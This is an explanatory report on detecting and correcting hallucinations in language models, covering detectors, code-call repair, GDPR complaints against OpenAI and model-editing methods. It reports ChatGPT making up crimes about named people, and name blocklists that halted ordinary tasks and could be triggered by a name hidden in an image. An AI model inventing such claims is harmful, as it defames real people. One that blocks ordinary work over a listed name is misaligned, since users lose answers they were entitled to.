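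How much a false alarm matters depends on what the operator does with flagged answers. If the operator in the invented example blocks them all, the share of false answers drops from 5% to 1.1% among the 9,220 that remain, but 380 users lose a good answer. Rewriting flagged answers instead keeps most of the good ones but leaves more errors. If the rewriter fixes two thirds of the 400 real errors and spoils 5% of the 380 sound answers, users see 252 false answers, about half of the original 500. These include 133 errors the rewriter failed to fix, 19 it introduced and 100 that were never flagged.

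### HaluGate's word-level checks

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, released a faster detector called HaluGate in December 2025. HaluGate first sorts the questions, because a poem about autumn doesn't need a fact check. This takes about 12 milliseconds, and the sorting model was right 96.4% of the time in validation.

If a question is factual and the system has retrieved information to answer it, HaluGate compares the answer with that information. In vLLM's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate uses one model to flag "1950" and "500 meters" as unsupported and another to check each flagged phrase against the source. The second model removes the flag if the source supports the phrase, and otherwise labels the phrase as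 a contradiction or as unverifiable.

The second test is there because the first, word-level detection, is weak. On its own, word-level detection missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59%. The second test can remove false flags, but it can't find errors that the first one missed. vLLM reports no score for the two tests combined.

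The whole check typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases, on an ordinary processor. Longer sources take longer: detection alone needs about 125 milliseconds for a source of 4,000 tokens and 365 for one of 16,000. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost per question:

average cost = sorting + p × (detection + k × explanation)

Here p is the share of questions that need a check and k is the average number of flagged phrases. With typical times of 12, 45 and 18 milliseconds, p = 0.5 and k = 1, the average time is 43.5 milliseconds. The developers found that 40 to 60% of questions could skip the check.

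HaluGate flags phrases in an answer but doesn't rewrite them. The operator can have it block the answer, put a warning at the top, pass the flagged phrases to other software, or only log them. Logging is a sensible start because the operator can count false alarms before they affect any users.

The closest thing to an independent test of HaluGate's detector is a test of LettuceDetect, which inspired it. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) ran seven detection methods on 6,461 texts from six datasets. LettuceDetect scored 0.83 on questions from RAGTruth, which supplied its training examples, but only 0.31 on summaries from another dataset and 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six kinds of task when given a written instruction and time to reason. An operator whose documents differ from a detector's training data may therefore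 do better with a general model, if users can wait for the check, which vLLM estimates would take GPT-4 2 to 5 seconds.

Huang and Lane also found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. One detector was trained on data in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, and it flagged far too much when errors were rare.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*. For example, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) lists LettuceDetect's F1 on RAGTruth as 0.589, while Huang and Lane's figures for three parts of the same dataset range from 0.61 to 0.83. The figures differ probably because Huang and Lane average over answers, including the many that contain no error.

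Itkin's contribution is to use the order of the words. In RAGTruth, the word after a hallucinated one is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a sound one. Taking neighbouring words into account raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.84. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen sound passage, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

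### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

If a factual question comes with no source, HaluGate can only label the answer "unverified". Other detectors try to fill this gap by using the numbers that a model computes internally for every token it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, feed these numbers into a simple formula called a probe:

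p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of internal numbers at one layer of the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay and can flag a suspect token in the middle of a sentence.

To train the probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the details in thousands of answers and label each detail as supported or not. On answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version with small trainable additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, takes more computation and scored 0.71.

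The better probe caught about 70% of invented details and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. At that rate, an answer with 20 correct details has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. Highlighting doubtful words could still be useful, but blocking every flagged answer would block most long ones. Some of these false alarms may be errors in the labels rather than by the probe. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

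Obeso and colleagues also had a system stop and decline to answer when the probe's score got too high. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions on SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

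Independent tests of similar detectors are mostly discouraging. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested several in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which one kind of task, writing text from structured data, produces far more hallucinations than the others. A rule that flagged every answer to that task and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. The leading detectors scored 0.70 to 0.75, so they may have learned little more than to recognise the task. On a different dataset they performed close to chance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one field don't work in others.

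Obeso and colleagues' probes held up better, with an AUC of 0.91 on medical questions that weren't in their training data. They were trained on about 25,000 varied examples to detect false facts, whereas the RAGTruth tests mostly concern conflicts with a supplied text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The highest-scoring detectors used the model's internal activity, but their scores varied widely. For the same model, one had an AUC of 0.93 on an agent's use of software tools and 0.67 on summaries. Operators would have to test a detector on their own traffic before trusting it.

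A business that rents a model usually can't see the model's internal activity, but it could pay to run a second, open model with a probe attached and pass the finished answer through that. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when they were used on another model's text.

Probes can also trigger corrections. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to flag doubtful claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B, which then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it reduced hallucinations by about 31% without retraining. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good corrections, combined with choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, raised the reduction to 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors initially,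 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from later sentences being more accurate because the corrections were already in the text.

An operator who can detect an error inside a model can't necessarily fix it there. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could identify hallucinations, but that pushing the model's activity in the direction the probes had found did not correct the answers. Prasad and colleagues had the model write out its corrections instead.

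### Repairing invented programming calls by fixed rules

Language models also hallucinate when they write code. A common error is to call a function that doesn't exist, such as `read_exel` instead of `read_excel` in the Python data library pandas. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair such calls without a language model.

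The program converts the code into a tree that shows which functions it calls and which libraries it loads. It then loads those libraries and lists the functions they contain. If the code calls a function that isn't on the list, the program replaces the function's name with the valid name that differs by the fewest letters. It can also add a missing import, the line that loads a library. A few rules cover context, such as not opening a .csv file with a function for Excel files.

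On 200 short Python programs, 161 of them faulty, it found 87.6% of the faulty ones and raised no false alarms. It repaired 77.0%. Checking all 200 took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

| Fault | Programs | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Wrong function name | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Function doesn't fit the context | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |

The perfect precision is less certain than it seems, because only 39 of the programs were sound. A checker that wrongly flagged 7% of sound programs would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 39. The researchers also had GPT-5 write the test programs for the kinds of fault they were targeting, so real code may contain a different mix of faults.

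Code allows firmer checks than prose because a library contains a complete list of its own functions. A checker can compare each function name with the list for the installed version, and a call to a name that isn't there will fail. No comparable list of true sentences exists. A claim that a source doesn't mention may still be true, and the same fact can be worded in many ways, so a checker of prose has to estimate meaning.

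This advantage ends when the right fix depends on what the code is meant to do. In one failed repair, the program changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, a real function, although the task called for an average, `np.mean`. The changed code would run but give the wrong result, which is harder to notice than a crash. Khati and colleagues suggest that a future tool should correct the clear cases automatically and show the ambiguous ones to the programmer.

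### When the source is wrong

Checking whether the source supports an answer would not have caught Google's answer about eating rocks, because the source contained the same claim. Rewriting an answer to match its source can also introduce an error. If the source lists New York City's old minimum wage of $15, the system would change a correct answer of $16 to $15.

The developers mostly deal with this objection by limiting what they promise. Wang and colleagues confine their service to errors that can be found by checking the source, and vLLM treats whatever the system looked up as true. This is reasonable for summaries, which only have to be faithful to the document. It's less satisfactory for a chatbot that gives advice, because users want to know what the law is, even if the city's web page gets it wrong.

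Using more than one source would help, but only if the sources are independent and someone decides which takes priority. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that many correction systems search for evidence in only one way, which exposes them to gaps and slant in what they find. It adds that a model checking its own answer may repeat the reasoning that led to the error.

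### Errors that the rewrite adds

The most detailed audit of a system that checks and rewrites answers is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim in the answers with European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines, then examined all 606 claims that the first check had rejected.

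Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims were real hallucinations. In 235 cases the checker was wrong, 50 claims followed a different source, and 37 matched another version of the guidelines. Depending on the search method, between 45% and 51% of flags were correct, close to the 51% in the invented example above. Most published evaluations rely on the checker's verdicts. Researchers who did so here would report about twice as many caught hallucinations as there were.

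The system still reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, roughly a tenfold improvement, and the whole project cost $51.82. But the rewriting introduced 35% of the errors that remained. In most cases the system kept rewriting until the checker found no more errors, and false claims could pass the check.

Microsoft's short rewriting prompt offers some protection against false alarms damaging sound answers. GPT-4 can leave the text alone if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise changes only the faulty sentences. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a rewrite made an answer worse. They acknowledge that the service's effect in live use is still hard to measure, and that GPT-4's assessments may not match human judgement.

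Masimov and colleagues also found that the results changed from run to run. A single run caught only 36 to 41% of the hallucinations confirmed across all the runs, while three runs together caught 71 to 80%. Repeating the check is an easy way to find more errors, but an operator who acts on every flag also acts on the false alarms from all three runs, and the rewriter may spoil a correct claim each time.

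## False statements about named people: blocking or correcting

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, and the complaint tested whether anyone can use that right against a language model.

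### A date that OpenAI could not correct

According to the complaint, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date. It could filter ChatGPT's answers, but blocking the date would also block everything else about the person. OpenAI didn't want to block all information about a public figure, because the public has a right to be informed.

noyb replied that a technical limit does not suspend the law, so a company whose system can't produce accurate data about people shouldn't use it to produce such data. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement on a later case, the group adds that blocking only hides the false information, which stays in the system.

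OpenAI was right that blocking all of ChatGPT's answers about a politician over one wrong date benefits nobody. But it presented leaving the error in place as the only alternative, when it could also have trained ChatGPT to answer "I don't know" if it lacks a person's birthday.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even if nobody complains, a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate, given the purposes for which it uses them. Article 16 gives the person concerned the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Blocking the date might count as erasing it under Article 5, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy Article 16, because users still don't get the right date.

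The reference to purposes leaves room for argument. Canadian law also ties accuracy to purpose. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, reports that OpenAI said it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. A plausible but wrong date would be accurate enough for that purpose. The regulators instead considered how people use the answers, and reasoned that a birthday invitation needs less accuracy than the assessment of a job application.

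### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

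The model could write all of these names when used through OpenAI's API, so the block must have been in ChatGPT's surrounding software. It applied to both users' messages and ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media reported that a chat ended when a message contained a blocked name, and also when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The second message didn't contain the name, so the filter must have reacted to the answer. In an article quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he co-founded, Harvard law professor Zittrain likewise wrote that the chat broke down when his name was the answer to a question.

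The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days. According to Ars Technica, the company agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT was cutting off its responses at his name.

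The reasons for the other names are less certain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain had made no known complaint. ChatGPT could still name Mark Walters in answers, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

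Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* therefore objected that Ars Technica didn't really "know why" these names were on the list. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and existed to prevent false claims about people. The Canadian investigation later supported his account of the filter's purpose. OpenAI told the regulators that it puts a person's name on a blocklist when it can't correct a false statement or when it grants a deletion request, but this still doesn't explain why Zittrain and Faber were on the list.

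OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT had blocked the name David Mayer because one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", which suggests that a name could be added to the block list without anybody checking it. OpenAI unblocked the name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that others stayed blocked.

### What a blocked name costs

In ChatGPT, the filter prevented any answer from linking Hood's full name to the bribery story, however the user worded the question. But it also prevented ChatGPT from telling users that he was the whistleblower. The filter didn't cover products built on the API, and it might have missed an answer that called him only "the mayor".

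Blocking names also caused problems for other people. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have ChatGPT sort the class list. ChatGPT would probably also fail to discuss a web page that mentioned a blocked name, so a website owner could add one deliberately. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the name wouldn't have known why.

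The problem grows with the list and with the length of the document. If a share s of the population has a blocked name, the chance that a document with n people's names contains at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If one person in 10,000 has a blocked name, a class list of 25 pupils has a 0.25% chance of stopping ChatGPT, and a staff directory of 2,000 names has an 18% chance. Blocking six names, most of them uncommon, would affect far fewer documents. But each successful complaint adds a name, and one common name can affect more documents than many rare ones.

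By the time of the Canadian investigation, OpenAI had a procedure that avoids some of this:

1. The person reports the false statement through an online portal or by email, with links to the chat and enough detail to show what is wrong.
2. OpenAI verifies that the information belongs to this person, for example through an email address or phone number.
3. It checks whether the model really produces the statement.
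4. It assesses the case, including whether the person is a public figure and whether other people have the same name.
5. It may try to fine-tune the model to correct the statement.
6. If it can't, it adds the person's name or other verified details to the blocklist.

The second step protects people who share a name but disadvantages the person who complains, because OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks a statement if it can't establish that it concerns this David Mayer and no other. The regulators criticised this gap, and OpenAI gave them no evidence of how many requests pass verification. The published report also doesn't include how often OpenAI tries the fifth step or how often it works. A blocklist also has the advantage that it can stay in place when OpenAI replaces the model, while a fine-tuned correction may have to be made again.

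OpenAI also told the regulators that it now has a narrower filter, which can block one detail about a public figure and let accurate details through. This undercuts its reason for refusing to filter a date of birth in 2024, which was that it would have to block everything else about the person too. The regulators welcomed the change, but their report contains no test of it. Filtering a date of birth is harder than filtering a name, because a sentence like "she turned 50 last Tuesday" reveals the date without stating it. Even when the filter blocks a wrong date, it doesn't supply the right one.

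### The murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, has three sons and has never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply.

On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked for a limit on the processing of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

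The story was false, but it gave the correct home town and the correct number and sex of the children, and noyb calls the age gap between the two boys "eerily similar" to the real one. The model may have learned something about Holmen's family in training. The matches could also be partly luck, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many families have three children. One answer can't settle this, but OpenAI could have asked the same model the same question many times. If every answer included Trondheim and three sons but the crime varied, the model had probably learned the family details and invented the rest.

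If a false statement comes from a false web page in the training data, a developer can remove the page before training the next model, but an invented murder has no such page to remove. OpenAI now uses a tool that masks private people's names and other identifying details in its training data, which should stop models from learning where somebody like Holmen lives. It may not stop a model from making up a story about a name it has never encountered. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts the most guessing about rare names, and having less data about a person could even make a guess more likely unless the model has also learned to decline.

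### Web search as a cure for false biographies

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT seemed to have stopped repeating the murder story. OpenAI had updated it to search the web when somebody asked who a person was, so it could base its answer on the pages it found. In its public statement, noyb writes that ChatGPT "has stopped telling lies about him being a murderer". In the complaint itself, noyb says only that a repeat may be less likely.

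The careful version of the claim fits the evidence better, because neither noyb nor OpenAI has published repeated tests. Even 100 answers without the story would only make it unlikely that the model tells it more than about 3% of the time. Asking the same question with web search off would be more informative, because it would show whether the model still invents crimes when it has no web pages to rely on. Holmen's original chat still existed when noyb filed the complaint, and a link to it would have shown the story regardless of what the new version of ChatGPT did.

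OpenAI has measured how search affects hallucinations about better-known people and subjects. The Canadian report gives these hallucination rates for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

| Type of question | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, such as the relationship between Edison and Tesla | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| People, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Biographies of notable people | 1.0% | 3.7% |

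Search helped most with biographies, where it removed nearly three quarters of the errors. The biography test measures errors per fact, so a longer biography is more likely to contain at least one. If errors are independent, a biography with 30 facts has a 68% chance of containing at least one error without search and a 26% chance with it.

Earlier models did much worse from memory. OpenAI gave the regulators results from PersonQA, its test of questions about people. Without web access, the models answered between 15.5% and 70% of the questions correctly, and 41% on average. The remainder includes questions the models declined to answer as well as false answers, because both lower accuracy. When the regulators asked for an assessment of how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals, OpenAI confirmed that it had never made one.

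None of these tests covers people like Holmen, who have little or no presence on the web. A search for a private person may find nothing, or somebody else with the same name, much as Google's overviews confused a Munich publisher with other companies. A search for Holmen, however, will now find news reports about the false murder story, and the model has to recognize that they refute it. Grok failed at a similar task with the posts about "MechaHitler".

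ChatGPT also searches only when the user switches search on or the system determines that a question needs newer or additional information. The regulators concluded that an optional tool doesn't fully solve the problem of accuracy. OpenAI has since added a way to nudge the model to search first when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. The federal regulator accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to get false information corrected. It relied on the company's description, and its report contains no figures on how often the nudge produces a correct answer.

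Web search can also reduce privacy. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators put the same questions to GPT-4 with web search and GPT-3.5 without it, and GPT-4 disclosed more personal information. Someone who complains about a false story may therefore find that ChatGPT replaces it with accurate details about their life that they didn't want compiled.

### Whether the right reaches the weights

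noyb doesn't consider the Holmen case solved. It argues that the incorrect data may still be in the model and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as much as data it shows to users. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, says AI companies can't just "hide" false information while they go on processing it. The group adds that ChatGPT by default uses conversations for training, so the murder story could have found its way into later training data. In its view, Holmen could be sure that the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model.

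OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models don't store copies of their training data. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, and there is no record of which text changed which weight. The company says it therefore can't "untrain" a model on one person's data. It can stop the data from appearing in answers and filter it out of future training. The regulators accepted that blocking might be the only practical alternative when a correction fails.

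European regulators have differed on whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they don't, so people can demand rectification of a system's output but not of the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data can't automatically count as anonymous, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary. The GDPR could therefore apply to a model's weights, but this doesn't establish that a particular model contains Holmen's data, let alone a false statement about him.

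It is also uncertain whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, written for an association of privacy professionals, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A limerick about Holmen robbing a bank would presumably appear fictional. The murder story should count as personal data on this test, because it gave his full name, his home town, a month and a prison sentence, all in the tone of an encyclopedia.

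If the law covers only outputs, OpenAI could comply with a filter or search that works reliably. If it also covers weights, the company would have to change the model or show that it no longer contains the data. It is uncertain whether anyone can correct a single fact in the weights without side effects. noyb's request for fine-tuning assumes that OpenAI can. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it sometimes tries, so the company does not consider such corrections impossible in every case.

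A disclaimer is a weaker defence than blocking or correcting. The Canadian investigators found that OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" was in small grey type at the bottom of the page. In one of their tests, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project and repeated the claim when they asked again. A reader who follows the advice to check an answer needs a source, and GPT-3.5 never gave one.

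### What regulators have obtained so far

Neither of noyb's complaints had produced a published decision by the autumn of 2026. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the complaint about the date of birth. In September 2024 it concluded that it couldn't decide the case alone, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, had no later entry and listed the complaint as pending 19 months after noyb filed it. The Holmen complaint also moved to Ireland, from Norway. noyb recorded in June 2025 that the Irish regulator was in charge, and Jansen wrote on 14 October 2026 that the regulator was still handling the case.

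noyb had tried to prevent this. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Holmen complaint argues that OpenAI's Dublin office has no real say over the model, because a search on LinkedIn found only 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. It accuses the company of seeking "protection by inaction" in Ireland. The long wait doesn't prove that charge, but it has left both people without a ruling on whether their data must be corrected.

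A case that Ireland did close suggests what a settlement might contain. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for the data it held about them, including anything used for training. OpenAI explained that its training data isn't indexed by person. It searched for the person's verified email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The person had said they were still dissatisfied, but didn't reply when the regulator asked about the outcome, so the regulator treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. A filter that recognises an email address would not have helped Holmen, because the false murder story about him didn't contain one.

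Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. By then, no other European authority had published a final decision on violations from ChatGPT's launch period. People and companies may get quicker results from defamation law, under which a Munich court took less than four months to ban Google from repeating false claims about two publishers.

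Canada has produced the most detailed findings. The four regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information in the training data and outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By then the company had retired both models. The federal regulator considered the matter "conditionally resolved" because of the nudge to search, the narrower filter, the masking of training data and further promises. One promise was to test whether ChatGPT can refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even when a web page lists them. OpenAI must also report quarterly until it has kept all its commitments.

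The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the regulators of Alberta and British Columbia did not consider the case fully resolved. Their laws require consent for the personal data that OpenAI had collected from the web, and they found that the company had not obtained this consent and could not, a problem that correcting ChatGPT's answers would not fix.

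## Changing a fact or a bias inside a released model

The correction that noyb wanted for Arve Hjalmar Holmen is an example of model editing: changing what a trained model says about a chosen fact by a small, targeted change. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) defines the goal in two lines. If M is the original model and M* the edited one, then

M*(x) = the new answer, if x is the edited question or is related to it

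M*(x) = M(x), if x is unrelated

An edit to a released model should change every answer related to the corrected fact and leave the rest alone, but it is difficult to decide which answers are related. When a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is the prime minister married to?" should change too, but the old prime minister's birthplace should not.

### How ROME locates and rewrites a fact

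The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer. Finally, they reran the noisy sentence, restoring one piece of the recorded activity at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

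Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens.

ROME treats one matrix of weights in such a module as a lookup table. The matrix W turns a key k, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, into a value v, a list that stands for what the model has stored about it. An edit takes three steps:

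1. Compute the key. Put the subject's name after 50 short random texts, run them through the model, and average the activity at the name's last token.
2. Find the new value. Search for the output of the module that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that a Space Needle relocated to Paris is still a tower.
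3. Change the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C summarises the keys that the edit should disturb least, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The division scales the change so that W′k = v.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests the editing method ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that the model could not have learned as facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the edited statements, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

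Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. An edit can also cause new hallucinations. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine.

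### An edit worked through with small numbers

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each instead of thousands, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. The edit should map the subject's key k = (1, 0) to the value v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so the new matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
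|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), a subject with no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a subject with some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds and the key (0, 1) is untouched. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 times the gap, even though nobody wanted to change anything about that subject. In general, a bystander with the key q moves by

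(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C can reduce this damage if keys like (0.6, 0.8) occur often. Let C have the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), which gives that direction ten times the weight of the perpendicular one. The value for (0.6, 0.8) then moves only to about (0.51, 0.89). But the value for (0, 1), which the edit left unchanged before, now moves to (0.64, 0.36). C shifts the damage towards subjects that are rare in the Wikipedia sample. A real layer has far more directions where the damage can go, but the trade-off is the same.

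### Limiting the damage to other facts

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. In the example, if one of five layers supplies a fifth of the change, the bystander's value in that layer moves only from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.48, 0.92). Spreading the change helps if the two subjects are less similar in the other layers. If they are equally similar in every layer, the five small shifts may together do about as much damage as one large shift.

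AlphaEdit permits only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of keys. To protect (0.6, 0.8) in the example, the edit may respond only to the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). The edited subject still gets its new value, and the protected one keeps its old value exactly. However, the value for (0, 1) moves to (0.75, 0.25), and the edit can't protect that key as well because each key has only two numbers. In a real layer, each additional protected fact can also leave less room for edits.

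### Corrections stored beside the model

Another approach leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell compares it to giving a student a notebook of corrections instead of trying to change what the student believes. SERAC, a method from Mitchell's group, keeps a list of corrected facts and decides for each question whether one of them should override the model. Ten thousand corrections interfere with one another less when they are stored in a notebook than when they are all made to the same weights. Mitchell suggests that when the notebook gets too full, a developer could train a copy of the model to imitate the model and notebook together, then start a new notebook.

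Success depends on correctly deciding when a correction applies. A rule that is too narrow misses rephrased questions, while one that is too broad interferes with other answers. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares its method with GRACE and WISE, which also store corrections in added parameters, and with two methods that change the weights. The table gives the results after 7,000 edits to Meta's open model Llama-3.

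| | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| WISE | 59% | 57% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 92% | 85% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE applies a correction when the question closely matches the stored one and otherwise mostly leaves the old answer in place. The two methods that changed the weights had ruined the model by this point. At 15,000 edits, MEMOIR's success on rephrased questions had fallen to 78%.

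A notebook of corrections is much like a knowledge base. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies GRACE as a form of retrieval, not true editing. Corrections can go out of date just as web pages can, so an operator who chooses this approach takes on the same upkeep that New York City's chatbot needed.

### Whether related facts change too

Mitchell illustrates the problem of related facts with a model edited to make Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. When asked about the prime minister's children, the edited model should answer about Sunak's children, not Boris Johnson's. In 2023, Mitchell said that MEND, an earlier method from the same group that predicts changes to the weights, did this poorly and that SERAC was better but far from perfect.

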